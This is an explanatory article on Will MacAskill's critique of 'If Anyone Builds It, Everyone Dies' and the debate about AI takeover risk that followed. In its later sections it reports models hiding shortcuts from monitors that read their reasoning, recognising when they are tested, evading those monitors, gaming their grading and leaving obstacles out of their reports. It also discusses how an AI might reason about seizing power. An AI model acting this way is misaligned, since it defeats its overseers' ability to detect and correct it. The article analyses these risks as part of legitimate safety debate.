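# MacAskill's critique of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

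## What the book claims and what MacAskill answered

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at almost every mental task, would kill every human being if anyone built it with present methods. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. The same month, the philosopher Will MacAskill published a short, mostly negative review. MacAskill also worries about AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control of the world from humans, but he disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how likely disaster is and what would prevent it.

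### The argument of the book

Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis, which *IABIED Book Review* quotes in full, is that everyone dies if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. They allow that engineers could in principle build a safe one. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, Soares put the claim a little more softly than the book's title does, saying that if anyone builds an AI better than the best human at every mental task, the death of everybody is "the most likely outcome".

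The book's argument starts from how companies make AI. Engineers do not write the rules a chatbot uses to answer a question. *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (AI Frontiers, 2025) explains that they start with billions of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output and which start at random values. A training program gives the model an example, checks its output against the right answer, and slightly adjusts every weight to make the right answer more probable. After billions of repetitions of this process, called gradient descent, the model gives intelligent answers, although nobody chose the value of any weight. Companies then usually train the model further by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Yudkowsky and Soares say that such AIs are "grown, not crafted".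 *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, a MIRI page in the book's online supplement, acknowledges that this method has never required anyone to understand intelligence.

From this they draw their second step, that training produces drives nobody chose. Training rewards behaviour, and several different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. *IABIED Book Review* gives an example that Yudkowsky and Soares do not use. In 2022 researchers trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game called CoinRun, always placing the coin at the end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the AI still ran to the end and rarely picked the coin up. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" had earned identical rewards in training, and the AI had learned the wrong one. MIRI's *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* makes the same point about chatbots: the training data do not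 separate doing what is helpful from doing what makes a person say it was helpful, and some models have ended up with something like an urge to flatter. The CoinRun researchers could have fixed the problem by scattering the coins during training. Much of the later argument between the two sides is about whether developers can do the equivalent for a superintelligence, which will have opportunities they cannot recreate in training.

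The book's main illustration is human evolution. Ancestors who liked sweet, energy-rich food left more descendants, and once those descendants could reshape their surroundings, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. On this view, an AI that gains power over its surroundings would likewise find some state of the world that satisfies its drives but has nothing to do with human welfare.

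Such an AI need not hate anyone. Most people wish orangutans well, but people still clear their forests to use the land for something else. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to pursue its odd ends with great persistence, and they cite OpenAI's model o1 as an early sign of this. Its testers had asked it to retrieve files by breaking into computer systems, but one of the servers was not running because the programmers had made a mistake. The model found an open port, started the server and finished the job. This is evidence of persistence at a task humans had set, but the argument also needs evidence of an alien goal, which this episode does not provide.

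Yudkowsky and Soares are sure of the outcome even though they say the AI's goals are unpredictable. They compare the contest to a game against Stockfish, a chess program that will predictably win even though nobody can foresee its moves. *IABIED Book Review* compares the goals to a lottery ticket, which one can confidently expect to lose without knowing the winning number. The lottery comparison works only if goals that leave room for humans are a tiny share of those that training might produce. Training is not a random draw, though, and a critic who thinks developers can aim it even moderately well will not accept those odds.

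Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody can aim superintelligence well enough, so they conclude that governments must stop its development everywhere, under a treaty that the great powers enforce. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless there is an aggressive policy response soon.

### MacAskill's review

MacAskill is one of the founders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. He had a reputation for being relaxed about AI. When his book *What We Owe the Future* came out in 2022, Eli Lifland (2022) argued in *My take on What We Owe the Future* that it underestimated the risk of takeover by misaligned AI. By early 2025 MacAskill was talking publicly about AI compressing a century of technological progress into less than ten years, but his earlier reputation persisted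 and affected how some people read his critique of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

MacAskill posted the review on X, where it got more than a hundred thousand views, and on his Substack, Both/And, as "A short review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies". He called the book "disappointing" and made four main criticisms.

- Evolution gives a layperson the gist of how AI training works, but it is a bad guide to the difficulty of alignment (getting an AI to try to do what its developers or users intend), because developers can aim, test and correct in ways that evolution could not.
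- Yudkowsky and Soares tacitly assume a discontinuity, a sudden and large jump in AI ability, where MacAskill expects progress that may be very fast but is still gradual.
- They run together imperfect alignment, where an AI does not always try to do what was intended, and catastrophic misalignment, where it tries hard to disempower humanity whenever it has the opportunity; an AI with the wrong goals might, for instance, be cautious enough to prefer a safe bargain with humans to a gamble on seizing power.
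- The worldwide ban they propose is very unlikely to happen, could do harm if governments carried it out badly, and draws attention away from more practical measures.

MacAskill also had lesser complaints. He found the parables and the fictional scenario distracting, and he had hoped for a worldview that had been updated for recent developments in machine learning and that responded to past criticism. "I did not get that," he wrote, in a passage quoted in *Book Review* (Alex M and Duncan B, 2026). This last complaint is only partly fair, because Yudkowsky had changed his mind, though he had become more pessimistic. He used to stress that an AI with almost all human values, but missing one or two, could still ruin the future. In a private remark that Rob Bensinger of MIRI later made public, he explained that the book gives this idea little room because he now thinks current methods are too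 crude to get that close.

MacAskill also praised Yudkowsky and Soares for saying plainly what they believe and for showing how much the AI that companies built had surprised people. He liked their analogies, except for one that he thought they relied on too heavily. But he was still disappointed. He later explained that he had not expected the book to convince him, but that it was their chance to give the strongest version of their case, and the arguments were worse than he had expected.

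### Who replied

The longest reply came from Bensinger. He had a hand in the project as a member of the MIRI communications team that assembled the book's online resources, but he wrote on his own behalf, with ideas and phrasing from several colleagues. He mainly argued that the book's case does not rest on evolution alone, that it still holds if AI progress is gradual, and that alignment good enough for a weak AI may not hold for a strong one.

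Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher who also wrote in a personal capacity, addressed only the first charge. He argued that MacAskill had removed the premises that connect the evolution analogy to the book's conclusion. He said he did not know MacAskill and had read little of his other work, so his guess about what MacAskill had missed might well be wrong.

The third reply came from outside MIRI. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the independent writer Zvi Mowshowitz ("thezvi") went through the review point by point. He thought the book had already answered the points about evolution, denied that it relies on a discontinuity, and called the distinction between kinds of misalignment "at best deeply confused". He answered the objection that a ban is unlikely with "Well, not with that attitude." But he also said that the book is right to state its authors' full demand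 because it is what they believe, though he considered them overconfident and did not endorse all of it himself.

### What MacAskill does and does not believe

Bensinger's reply began by misstating MacAskill's position, and much of the early discussion went to correcting this. Bensinger thought MacAskill agreed that companies were racing to build something that threatened the whole world, but was "more or less calling on governments to sit back and let it happen". He said this view required alignment to be fairly easy with the help of AI assistants, progress to stay slow enough, careless companies to behave about as well as careful ones, and whoever ended up with power to use it wisely. He pointed out that even someone 90% sure of all four would be accepting a 10% chance of ruin, and that nobody would put their family on a plane with those odds.

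Buck Shlegeris thought Bensinger's reading was a straw man. Shlegeris heads Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping untrustworthy AI under control, and is more worried about AI than MacAskill is. He pointed out that MacAskill had written, "I think the risk of misaligned AI takeover is enormously important." In his view, when someone says that things will probably be fine because of some feature of the world, people at MIRI often mistake this for a plan that is guaranteed to work. He thought Bensinger had likewise mistaken MacAskill's objections to an argument for near-certain doom for a strategy of racing ahead. Oliver Habryka, who disliked the review for other reasons, partly blamed MacAskill's wording. Read literally, MacAskill's sentence on the book's proposal dismissed any law against companies charging ahead as they had been doing, but Habryka guessed that he had meant only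 a crude and immediate global ban.

MacAskill confirmed most of this in his reply. He said he did not want governments to stay passive, and that he favoured government monitoring of computing power because society does better with more options. He also did not trust the builders of superintelligence to use it well, and much of his recent work is about how humanity could waste the future even if alignment succeeds. He accepted Habryka's criticism of his wording. He had some sympathy with the complaint that the review did not sound alarmed enough, since many of its readers would not know his wider views. He added that the option of slowing AI down later would be extremely valuable, and that the present situation is crazy.

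MacAskill also wrote that the risk of an existential catastrophe through AI takeover is "high, but not extremely high", and gave 1% to 40% as an example. The range is wide because it describes an outlook he shares with several people more pessimistic than he is, including Shlegeris. He recalled giving his own estimate on a podcast as 1% to 10%, though he said much depends on what one counts. These figures are not directly comparable with MIRI's 90%, which is the chance of extinction if governments do little, but differences in definition cannot explain so large a gap. Even a 1% risk of existential catastrophe would give governments little reason to relax.

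Bensinger conceded that he had been overconfident and said he should have put a set of dilemmas to MacAskill instead of arguing against his best guess at MacAskill's view. But he did not think the fault was all his. He argued that "enormously important" could be a polite way of describing a risk of one in ten thousand, especially from someone he remembered as unworried about near-term catastrophes. He also maintained that most people who read the review would have leaned toward the same interpretation, and would never have inferred that MacAskill found the situation frightening or the companies reckless.

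Shlegeris disagreed, and reported that AI models he had asked to compare the two texts found Bensinger's summary unfair based on the review alone. That is some evidence of what the words mean, but little evidence of how people scrolling through X understood them. Two human cases support the other side. Mowshowitz notes that the economist Tyler Cowen linked to the review in a list of dismissive reactions to the book. In March 2026, Alex M and Duncan B, who write for the website of an Australian communist party, cited it as confirmation that the book is badly argued, and went through MacAskill's charges without mentioning that he also fears a takeover. Neither case shows anyone concluding that MacAskill wanted governments to do nothing. But both suggest that MacAskill's worry was lost when people passed the review on, and this was the part of his defence that Bensinger cared most about.

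Bensinger thought that once the misreading was cleared up, the two sides agreed on most of what should guide decisions, including the value of being able to slow down and the need for governments to get involved. He thought a post that reached a hundred thousand people should have said so. Shlegeris replied that Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen their book's central claim. They could have argued that the risk is unacceptably high, which MacAskill would not have disputed, but they argued that superintelligence on the current path is overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone. Shlegeris thought it reasonable for a reviewer to answer that claim.

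## Whether evolution is a guide to how AI training goes wrong

Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution to argue that training an AI to do something does not make the AI want to do it. They make this argument mainly in their fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", and MacAskill's first objection is to that chapter.

### The analogy

Natural selection favours traits that raise inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism spreads its genes, including through copies that relatives carry. Besides sucralose, the book uses the example of birth control. Ancestral humans who enjoyed sex left more descendants, and those descendants inherited the desire but found a way to satisfy it without having children. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could have predicted these inventions from the selection pressure alone. They expect a superintelligence's goals to be just as hard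 to predict, and just as far from what its developers trained it for.

Soares had made the argument before, in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. Humans might have evolved a preference for whatever food they believed would help them spread their genes, but they ended up with a complicated set of tastes. He similarly expects AIs to care about odd, specific things that happened to go along with reward during training.

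The book's online resources apply this to an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, quotes the example in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. The AI may have come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner, and most likely has several such preferences at once. Any of them would lead it to paint the barn. They would lead to different behaviour only if the AI found another way to satisfy them.

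Sucralose is the weaker of the book's two human examples. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* objects that sucralose may bring people closer to evolution's "goal", and someone surrounded by cheap sugar could indeed be healthier after switching to a sweetener. Birth control is harder to dismiss because people use it to have fewer children.

### MacAskill's objection

MacAskill thinks evolution is a fine way to show that training does not automatically produce the intended behaviour in situations unlike those met in training, but he denies that it indicates how difficult alignment is. He argues that AI developers will be trying to make systems that behave as intended in new situations, whereas evolution was not, in any meaningful sense, trying to produce beings that would go on maximising their fitness in new environments.

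Developers also have tools that evolution lacked. They can watch an AI in a very wide range of environments, including some chosen to make it misbehave. They can shape an individual mind in detail throughout training, whereas natural selection could only pick among randomly varied genomes. Interpretability tools, which researchers use to work out what a network is computing internally, give developers a partial view of the mind they are making. Developers can also train an AI away from a general desire to replicate or gain power, which evolution rewarded very strongly.

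Quintin Pope had made a similar case in 2023, in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Evolution had no chance to penalise a craving for ice cream because there was none in the ancestral environment, but developers can penalise an AI for behaviour they dislike. Pope also pointed out that AIs meet human values directly in their training data. These are good reasons to expect developers to do better than evolution. But developers can only penalise behaviour that has already appeared or that someone has thought to provoke, and Yudkowsky and Soares worry that an AI will want something nobody has thought of yet.

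MacAskill used another analogy to dispute the idea that goals compatible with human survival are too rare for developers to hit. Most ways of pointing a gun would miss the target, but that is little evidence about whether someone who is aiming will hit it. Harms agreed that the number of possible goals proves nothing by itself, and said the argument also needs the claim that training pushes only weakly towards the right ones.

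Harms worried more about whether companies would be careful than about what careful developers could do. He thought it possible to train a system that stays somewhat reliable in new situations, and he described the minimum he would want from anyone attempting human-level AI. They should choose a simple, well-understood goal that would not cause a catastrophe if the AI gained far more power than expected. They should train the AI in many environments, some adversarial, then test it in strange new ones and start again from scratch if it failed. Harms predicted that the first company to reach human-level AI would not put much effort into this, and he offered to bet on it. MacAskill's list describes what developers can do, so it does not address Harms's worry about whether they will do it.

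### What chapter 4 argues

Gillen, Bensinger and Harms all accept that MacAskill's differences are real. Mowshowitz said that the book and many other people had answered the points about evolution, but he did not say what the answers were. Gillen did. He thought MacAskill had blamed the analogy for failing to do work that the chapter gives to other premises. In his reconstruction, which he reordered to make the logic clearer, the argument runs as follows:

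1. Evolution, together with a series of examples from AI, shows that the link between a training environment and the resulting preferences is complicated and that nobody understands it well. The book calls the odd effects in this link "complications". From this it follows only that alignment is not trivial and that fools should not attempt it.
2. Some complications are hard to spot, and some are hard to patch. Gillen thinks this would support an intermediate level of difficulty, though the book does not draw that conclusion explicitly.
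3. Some complications show up in an AI's behaviour only after a lot of deliberation and learning, or after it has reflected on itself and corrected itself, or after AIs have built new AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that removing every complication is unrealistically hard with anything like current understanding.

On this reading, MacAskill's list mainly concerns finding and patching complications. Developers can use testing and interpretability to find them, and can try to patch them by shaping the AI in fine detail and training away a desire for power. Gillen replied that the book's many examples of strange behaviour in language models show that current techniques do neither well. He also complained that MacAskill had ignored the delayed complications, although the strong conclusion depends on them.

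Gillen also objected that the analogy was about what comes out of a single training run, whereas the differences MacAskill cited between evolution and AI training were about the whole process of developing an AI. Shlegeris asked which of those differences could not apply to a single run. Gillen replied that by a single run he meant gradient descent working through a training set, with nobody examining the results and making adjustments, so at least the fine shaping and the interpretability tools were not part of it.

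Shlegeris thought very few readers would confidently take the book this way. He accepted that Yudkowsky and Soares had not been precise about such things in a popular book, but he called it "an isolated demand for rigor" to hold MacAskill to a distinction they had not drawn. He also thought that if the chapter was about training in so narrow a sense, Yudkowsky and Soares needed to explain how it applied to training at companies, where people look at the results and adjust, and he could not remember them doing so.

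Gillen could not remember it either. He thought a general reader could manage without it, because if bad goals are hard to recognise from behaviour and fixes often fail in new situations, it is easy to see what will happen when developers check an AI's behaviour and adjust it. He cited a passage as evidence that the chapter needs its other premises. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares say that if every complication were visible early and easy to solve, their claim would be "if any fool builds it, everyone dies". Gillen also said that MacAskill's review convinced him at first, and that he changed his mind only after spending a day writing out the best version of it he could.

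Gillen seems right about the structure of the chapter. The passage about fools makes little sense if the analogy is meant to be the only support for the conclusion. But by Gillen's own account, the chapter supports the claim that some complications are hard to spot only briefly, with examples, and gives no support for the claim that some are hard to patch. MacAskill may have summarised the chapter badly but still identified where it needs more evidence. Harms also conceded that the main text does not fully explore whether the differences between evolution and AI training matter.

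### The argument without evolution

Bensinger offers some of that evidence in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He says that evolution mattered historically because it helped researchers notice the problem, and that it remains one useful way to see the problem. He then makes the argument in three steps without relying on evolution.

Bensinger says that training a mind hard for success tends to give it many complex internal forces that happen to balance out to produce success in training. He sees many signs of this in today's AIs, which have a mess of local and conflicting drives, some of them very strange, even when companies do their best to make them normal. When companies fix a problem, the forces behind it seem to remain. His example is a model that researchers have painstakingly trained to stay within its rules, but that breaks them as soon as users start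 writing in Portuguese. He concludes that developers will always have "shallow patches" available, which look convincing but fail under pressure.

This makes MacAskill's list look less reassuring, because good tests and fine control also help a developer remove every visible symptom without fixing the cause. Harms explains how that could happen when an AI is trained on human ratings. The ratings carry some information about what people want, but also noise and the raters' biases, and the AI learns all of it. If slaveholders had done the rating, he says, the AI would have learned to argue for slavery. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, whom Harms was answering, hoped that a wide enough range of training environments would prevent this. Harms called that wishful thinking, partly because he considers many company leaders reckless.

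A comment under Bensinger's reply discusses sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The commenter thought that the Chinese company Moonshot had done best at reducing it, apparently by relying less on human ratings and more on rewards that a program can check and on the model's criticism of its own answers. The commenter criticised the other companies for not trying this. But if the account is right, Moonshot is also an example of developers changing a cause of bad behaviour through ordinary experiment.

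MacAskill answered that none of Bensinger's points showed that takeover was overwhelmingly likely. Bensinger had called present alignment work insufficient rather than irrelevant, and MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that it would stay insufficient, given more time and help from more capable AIs. The Portuguese example is good evidence that some patches fail in new conditions, but it doesn't show how often better patches would fail, which we would need to know to support a conclusion as strong as the book's.

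### Breeding instead of natural selection

In 2022, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered natural selection a weak analogy for AI training, mainly because developers can shape training deliberately. He thought animal breeding was a better one. If someone bred humans for friendliness and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction), he thought they would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the whole range of things that humans now do. If the smartest of the friendly humans then kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thought it might break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* makes a similar correction in response to chapter 4.

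One reader found no answer to Christiano in the chapter's online resources and asked MIRI for one. Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI but is not a technical researcher, gave his own answer. Tigers are bright orange because their prey cannot easily tell orange from green. Selection made tigers hard for prey to see but did not constrain how they looked to anything else. Sabien expects training to produce similar surprises in whatever developers are not checking. Even deliberate breeding has given pugs and bulldogs breathing problems that nobody wanted, and breeders start with dogs, whose traits are mostly known. Sabien thinks AIs can vary in far more ways.

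Sabien had argued elsewhere that many different minds could pass the same tests, so developers have no reason to expect the one they intended. The reader objected that this ignores how neural networks learn. Gradient descent favours simple solutions that fit the data, so a strange solution is not likely just because countless strange ones exist. Developers can also specify billions of examples of what they want, which no breeder can do. Language models can speak perfect English, which nobody could breed a dog to do.

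The reader agreed that everyone might well die, and did not claim that alignment is easy, but objected that MIRI had misidentified the source of the danger. If developers accidentally reward the wrong things, they will get more of those things, which is a different failure from training correctly and getting something else. A colleague of Sabien's replied that the simplest solution that fits the data might still be one that humans would hate. That is a fair reply, but it shifts the argument to whether developers can choose the right data, and human evolution provides very little evidence about that.

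Christiano's breeding analogy leaves out an important part of human evolution. A commenter on Gillen's post pointed out that humans went from surroundings they could hardly change to surroundings they could remake, and so found much better ways to satisfy their old desires. The analogy includes no such change, but an AI might go from answering questions to being able to run its own technology without people. Developers would struggle to test how an AI would behave after that change. Similarly, an experimenter who wanted to find out how someone would behave as emperor of the galaxy would have to convince them that they were emperor, and they would not believe it.

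The careful breeders in Christiano's analogy partly avoid this problem, because they keep checking behaviour as abilities grow and never have to predict how a powerful agent will act from how a much weaker one did. But AI developers who worked this way would still face a first critical try, when an AI able to take over runs for the first time.

### How the tools have worked

Evidence from late 2026 bears on both spotting and patching, and some of it supports each side.

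Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, describes a patch that went wrong. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. In one training run, Google had a penalty for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied it to this written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the model was not necessarily taking fewer shortcuts overall. The share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

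This is close to what Bensinger means by a shallow patch. It also resembles Sabien's tigers, since the penalty applied to what the model wrote and the unwanted behaviour continued out of view. But the penalty was a mistake, and Google could count the hidden shortcuts. Google cited the episode to explain why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. The result is strong evidence that a patch can hide a problem, and some evidence that developers can notice when it has.

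A model may realise that it is being tested, and this problem of the disbelieving emperor has appeared well before any AI could hold an emperor's power. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports the company's tests of the model, described more signs that it knew when someone was evaluating it. Mowshowitz quoted the finding in November 2026 in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Neither finding shows that the model behaved well only because it was being watched. But MacAskill's first tool depends on behaviour in a test being a good guide to behaviour elsewhere, which becomes less safe to assume as models get better at telling the two apart.

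Some evidence also supports MacAskill. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra had, and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. Google found that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. These results suggest that developers can train capable models away from some kinds of bad behaviour, including sabotaging safety monitoring, which would matter in a takeover. The results would be stronger evidence if the models could not recognise when they were being tested.

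In two tests, OpenAI's new models more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file, that had blocked their work. The company added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, which substantially reduced these omissions. This helps Codex users, but Bensinger could reasonably call it another shallow patch, because instructions in one product do not change the model that people use elsewhere.

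Findings from interpretability research are more favorable to MacAskill. Researchers had long believed that a single neuron in a network usually mixes unrelated concepts, which makes networks hard to interpret. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued against this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimating that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function if positive and negative activations are counted separately. The following month, Anthropic reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Both findings weaken the claim that complications must stay hidden. But knowing what most neurons do is still far from knowing what goals the whole network would pursue if it had many more options.

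None of these results tests the delayed complications in Gillen's third step, on which the book's strongest conclusion depends. Developers have found problems in models that they could examine, retrain or hold back. An AI that has reflected at length on its own goals, or has built its successor, may have different kinds of problems. The reader who defended gradient descent against Sabien's argument assumed that people could look at the training data, but accepted that they could not do so once AIs were training other AIs on AI-generated data too fast for humans to monitor. Sabien's colleague asked whether this was not already most companies' plan.

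## Whether an imperfectly aligned AI would try to take over

MacAskill thinks that even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that training will leave an AI with goals nobody chose, it does not follow that the AI would try to seize power. He accuses the book of conflating two kinds of misalignment.

### The two kinds of misalignment

Today's models give plenty of evidence of what MacAskill calls imperfect alignment. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users is not doing quite what its developers intended. But it isn't trying to disempower anybody, and MacAskill denies that such examples are evidence of catastrophic misalignment.

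If developers cannot reliably get rid of flattery, they are somewhat more likely to also fail to get rid of something worse. How much more likely depends on what share of the goals an AI might end up with would lead it to attempt a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares think nearly all of them would, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money and computing power and nobody able to interfere. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. MacAskill can accept that an AI would want more resources, because his argument is about how much it would risk to get them.

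MacAskill used the example of a paperclip maximiser, a common hypothetical in writing about AI risk, which wants as many paperclips as possible and cares nothing for people. His version is superintelligent, but it is risk-averse and keeps its promises. It might prefer a deal that guaranteed it some paperclips to a takeover attempt that could leave it with none. He agreed that humans might be unable to make deals with AIs, but wrote that "the right response is to make sure that we can."

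The example depends on both traits, because risk aversion gives the AI a reason to accept a deal and promise-keeping gives humans a reason to expect the AI to stick to it. MacAskill and his colleagues have since worked out the idea of risk aversion in much more detail than that of promise-keeping.

### Why a risk-averse AI might take a deal

In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, recorded in February 2026, MacAskill compared AIs with people in rich democracies. He thinks these people rarely rebel because they have good lives and can be fairly sure of keeping them if they don't rebel. An AI that could expect a decent income from cooperating would also have something to lose.

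Offering an AI resources not to take over only works if the AI does not value resources linearly. An AI that did would be indifferent between $1 million for certain and an even chance of $2 million or nothing. In MacAskill's example, such an AI has a 50% chance of taking over a world economy worth about a quadrillion dollars, so humans would have to offer it $500 trillion to match the expected value of trying.

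*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works, proposes training AIs so that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last. Such an AI would choose $40 for certain over a half-chance of $100, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. The paper recommends a particular formula for how much an AI should value its wealth, w:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

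A larger α makes the AI more risk-averse. The value never exceeds 1, however rich the AI becomes, so a universe is worth barely more to it than a comfortable sum. Unusually, the formula also keeps the AI's willingness to gamble the same as it gets richer. Most people take bigger risks when they have more money, and an AI that did the same might become more inclined to rebel the more humans paid it.

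The paper's main example sets α at 0.01, with wealth measured in dollars. The AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that humans have a 51% chance of paying what they promise. It would cooperate for about $394, or a wage of roughly ten cents a day. The paper acknowledges that preferring this to a 50% chance of gaining the universe looks silly, but notes that an AI's attitude to risk need not seem sensible to humans.

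An AI can be far less timid and still be cheap to satisfy. For illustration, take an AI with an α of one in a million, so that a payment of s dollars is worth 1 − e^(−s/k) to it, where k is $1 million. Total victory is worth about 1. A takeover succeeds with probability p, and failure leaves the AI with nothing. Humans offer to pay s, and the AI thinks they will keep their word with probability q. It accepts if

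q(1 − e^(−s/k)) > p

An AI that valued resources linearly would instead accept only if q times its share of everything were greater than p. If both AIs put the chance of payment at 90%, they would demand the following:

| Chance that takeover succeeds | Price for the risk-averse AI | Price for the linear AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $0.12 million | 11% of everything |
| 50% | $0.81 million | 56% of everything |
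| 85% | $2.9 million | 94% of everything |
| 89% | $4.5 million | 99% of everything |
| 95% | no offer is enough | no offer is enough |

The risk-averse AI's price stays low until p gets very close to q. Once p passes q, no payment is enough, because even an infinite one would be worth only q to the AI. Humans therefore have to make q larger than p, and raising the offer beyond a few million dollars does almost nothing.

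This makes the AI's trust in humans very important. MacAskill told Wiblin that an AI could not sue anyone who broke a contract with it, and could not easily tell a real offer from a simulation that its developers had already run ten thousand times. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests that companies build a record of actually paying, set up a trust with a legal duty to meet AIs' reasonable requests, and never make fake offers in certain communication channels. Small payments also help, because an AI will more easily believe a promise of ten cents than a promise of half the universe.

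### Whether developers could train it

A company could write risk aversion into the document that describes how its models should behave, and then train them on it. It could also reward a model for cautious answers to hypothetical gambles. More ambitiously, the paper proposes offering AIs gambles for real money, training them to choose with the desired degree of caution, and then letting them spend the winnings, subject to safety checks. Another method would attach payments to ordinary training tasks, so that the same training made an AI more capable and more risk-averse.

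*Risk-Averse AIs* gives two main reasons to think that making an AI risk-averse is easier than giving it the right goals. The first is that developers can calculate which gamble a risk-averse AI should choose, whereas they often cannot tell whether a model that has written millions of lines of code followed its instructions. The second is that developers have much more room for error. A paperclip maximiser has the wrong goal, but if it is sufficiently risk-averse about paperclips, humans can still pay it to behave. This is a good answer to the lottery-ticket argument, because developers no longer need to find one of the few goals that leave room for humans.

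But the training gambles have to be large enough to reveal risk aversion. The AI in the table above would take a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $40, just as a linear AI would, because $100 is little compared with $1 million. The paper's more risk-averse AI would take the $40. Developers could aim for that level of risk aversion, but they could overshoot. An extremely risk-averse AI would rather steal $10 with near certainty than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

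A more serious difficulty is that nobody can safely train an AI on a real opportunity to take over the world. The paper suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and then testing on prizes of up to $100,000, but concedes that there is still "a huge gulf" between those prizes and world domination. In early experiments on language models, caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. Elliott Thornley, one of the paper's authors, described the experiments as small and called for bigger ones. The early experiments show how models choose when someone describes an enormous gamble to them, which is weaker evidence of what an AI would do if it believed it could win one.

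The paper also accepts that its method would fail against an AI that already wanted vast resources and was pretending otherwise. Such an AI would make cautious choices in training and rebel after deployment. The paper suggests that AIs might learn risk aversion before they understand their situation well enough to pretend, and cites an experiment in which 32 training examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. This is some evidence that AIs can learn risk aversion quickly, but whether a much more capable AI would learn it before it could pretend is still a guess.

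### What changes when the AI gets stronger

Bensinger objected that an imperfectly aligned AI which improves itself, makes scientific discoveries and gains influence will keep finding new and better options, and he expects its good behaviour to break down somewhere that matters. He did not object to imperfection in itself.

He applied the same point to risk aversion, which restrains an AI only while seizing power is the risky choice. Taking control is sometimes safer. For example, humans might build another, less risk-averse AI that endangered the first one, and the first could then want control because it was cautious.

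*Risk-Averse AIs* argues that a very cautious AI cares almost as much about softening a catastrophe as about preventing one. Suppose there is a 20% chance of something the AI regards as terrible, which only a successful takeover would prevent. If the AI rebels with a 50% chance of success, the chance of catastrophe falls to 10%. If it cooperates with a 51% chance of payment, the chance of catastrophe stays at 20%, but the chance that it happens and the AI has no money to soften it is only 9.8%, so the AI still cooperates. The argument works when money can soften whatever the AI fears, but it is much less convincing if the AI fears that someone will shut it down or take its money away.

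In reply to a similar objection, Thornley argued that a risk-averse AI with a salary worth $800 would attempt a takeover only if it thought its chance of success was above 99.97%. But that figure assumes the AI is certain of being paid. If it thought there was a 10% chance that humans would break their word, it would attempt a takeover at any chance of success above about 90%, however risk-averse it was. Greater risk aversion would reduce the salary needed for a deal, but the AI would have to trust humans more for that threshold to rise.

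MacAskill and the paper both accept that deals would stop working with an AI that was confident enough of winning. He told Wiblin that he was talking about fairly early AIs, not "godlike superintelligence". The restriction is sensible, but it removes much of the support for his own example, because the paperclip maximiser in his review was superintelligent. If such an AI could take over with near certainty, its risk aversion would not protect humans, who would have to rely on its promises.

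Mowshowitz thought MacAskill had missed the book's point here, writing that its whole thesis is that imperfect alignment is catastrophic in a superhuman AI. He took MacAskill to be saying that AIs would settle for a salary instead of taking over, which he called an "overwhelmingly pitiful deal", and he asked whether humans are risk-averse. He presumably meant that they are, and that this did not stop them from taking over the planet. *Risk-Averse AIs* instead suggests that risk aversion is a large part of why individual people so rarely try to conquer the world. Both can be true, because people are cautious about fighting other people, who might win, but took very little risk when they cleared the orangutans' forests.

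### Whether an AI would keep its promises

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page in the book's online supplement, considers a deal in which humans let a young AI grow into a superintelligence and the AI agrees to spend a good part of the universe's resources on a future that humans would like. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI would break the deal, because by then nobody could punish it and it probably would not value promises for their own sake.

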